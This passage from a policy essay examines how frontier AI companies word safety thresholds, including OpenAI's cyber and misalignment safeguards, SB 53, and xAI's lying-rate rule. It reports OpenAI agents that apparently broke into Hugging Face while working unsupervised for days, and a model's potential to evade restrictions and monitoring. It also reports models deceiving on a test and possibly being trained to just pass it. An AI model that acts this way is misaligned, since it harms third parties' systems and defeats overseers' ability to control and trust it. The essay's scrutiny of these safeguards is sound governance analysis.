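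The clause at issue is in a table with one column for the risks a capability creates and another for the safeguards it requires. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks column describes a model that could get round OpenAI's restrictions and monitoring if it had this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a cyberattack without human direction.

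OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the autonomy condition to apply to the safeguards too. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, so the safeguards weren't required, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Calvin answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article that presents the Midas Project's side, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion.

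The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It requires this protection for cyber but not for biology, which suggests OpenAI added it to address the risk that depends on autonomy. A second table also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

But the framework also lists the arguments a company can use to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. That argument would have little purpose if models without autonomy needed no such protection. So the critics' reading fits the text better, even if OpenAI is right about what it intended.

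How much OpenAI had to prove depended on which reading applied. On the critics' reading, it would have had to make a formal case that the model lacked autonomy or that other protections were adequate, which would have been difficult. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. Its own cyber range results suggested that the model's autonomy over long tasks had improved, and an American government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber problems after tens of hours.

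OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It applied safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, but it did not apply safeguards against misalignment because the model had not demonstrated autonomy.

### Why California's law raised the stakes

The dispute mattered legally because of SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. Nolan explains that it requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so. A company still decides what to commit to in its framework, but the state can now penalise it up to $1 million for each violation, according to Gallagher. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

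A law of this kind can discourage clear wording, because a company is less likely to face a penalty for breaking a vague promise. It can also lead companies to write a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

In the governance framework, OpenAI defines cyber offence risk as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by greatly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they can do. This definition plainly covers help for amateurs, which the 2023 version of High did not. The company then sets three tiers:

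- **Tier 1** covers models that are no more helpful than public sources, but also those that give material help to attackers using known methods.
- **Tier 2** repeats the April 2025 wording of High and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations".
- **Tier 3** repeats the wording of Critical.

OpenAI calls these tiers "measurable thresholds", but they contain no numbers and leave "reasonably hardened" undefined. The reference to small organisations makes Tier 2 slightly clearer, because an assessor knows whose abilities to consider. Tier 1 is too broad to be informative, since it includes both a model that repeats a textbook and one that helps with a campaign against several companies.

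### Judgement or exact scores

There is a serious case for leaving a threshold loose. Models gain abilities that nobody planned for, and a committee can consider them even if a fixed score doesn't measure them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the committee can also consider how sound a test was, which matters for results such as Astra's perfect score on known vulnerabilities.

Thresholds based on benchmark scores also go out of date. A company that had set its threshold at 60% on CVE-Bench in early 2025 would have needed a new test within a year.

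Companies can also avoid an exact limit or train models to stay just inside it. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI set a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher describes, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't cover such models. A later xAI model scored 49%. That score may be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained the model until it just passed.

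xAI's exact limit didn't stop the release, but it was still useful. Anyone could see that the model had exceeded it, so xAI had to defend an exception in public. Outsiders could not tell as easily whether a model had crossed OpenAI's High threshold.

OpenAI's record further weakens the defence of loose wording, because the company used exact scores to decide when to start treating a model as High but didn't publish them. In November 2025 it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cyber but below High, and in December it used the same sentence for GPT-5.2-Codex. Readers could not tell from that sentence how far below High either model was.

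Relying on judgement did work well when it led OpenAI to take precautions without waiting for proof, as it did in February and again in August 2026. A rule that required a definite finding would not have made the company act. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit, and the company largely did so in those two decisions.

The decision about misalignment safeguards turned out less well. OpenAI chose the less demanding reading, and five months later its agents broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working by themselves for days. Nobody can know whether the disputed safeguards would have prevented this. But under the critics' reading, OpenAI would have had to raise its internal protection to the High standard before the incident, or show why the model didn't need it.

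Google's framework was also unclear about when to test a model. It calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. The framework should be clear enough for two assessors to agree on whether such a large rise is material.

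Commercial pressure makes these ambiguities more dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Exact thresholds create the same pressure, but a company can give in to it more easily without breaking its own rules when the thresholds are vague.

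### What sharper wording could name

A clearer threshold would specify the class of target, how much human work is allowed, how often the model must succeed and what a success may cost. For example, OpenAI could have defined one route to High like this:

> Given a company's name, the model steals a specified file from the company's network in at least 3 of 20 attempts. A person spends no more than ten minutes on each attempt, and each success costs less than $1,000. The network has 50 fully updated machines, two-factor authentication at login and staff who respond to alarms.

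These numbers are only illustrative, but each makes specific something that the real wordings left open. The description of the network replaces "reasonably hardened". With the ten-minute limit on human work, it is clear whether a person who chooses the target or approves a step has intervened too much. For instance, one sequence of the GTG-1002 campaign involved only a few minutes of human work, which would have been within the limit.

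Some attackers care more about cost than success rate. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts, at $10 per attempt, would probably not reach the threshold above, but an opportunistic gang using it would spend only $500 per victim on average. A company would therefore need a second threshold for weakly defended targets, based on the cost per victim with no minimum success rate.

Chance would still affect the result. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of passing a test that requires 3 successes in 20 attempts, while one with a true rate of 30% has about a 96% chance. At 15%, the required rate, the chance is about 60%. More attempts would reduce wrong results, and assessors would at least have a measurement to argue about.

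To limit gaming, a company could publish the definition but keep its test networks secret and replace them regularly. It could also let its committee place a model above the threshold despite a low score, but require the committee to publish its reasons for placing one below despite a high score. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have taken its February 2026 precautions, and it could have discounted Astra's perfect score by explaining that the model might have seen the answers.

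Gallagher doubts that companies should write these definitions, and points to American accounting, where a specialist nonprofit sets the standards under a regulator's supervision. The policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep details such as the size of a test network out of legislation, but a specialist body could revise them as often as the companies now revise their frameworks.
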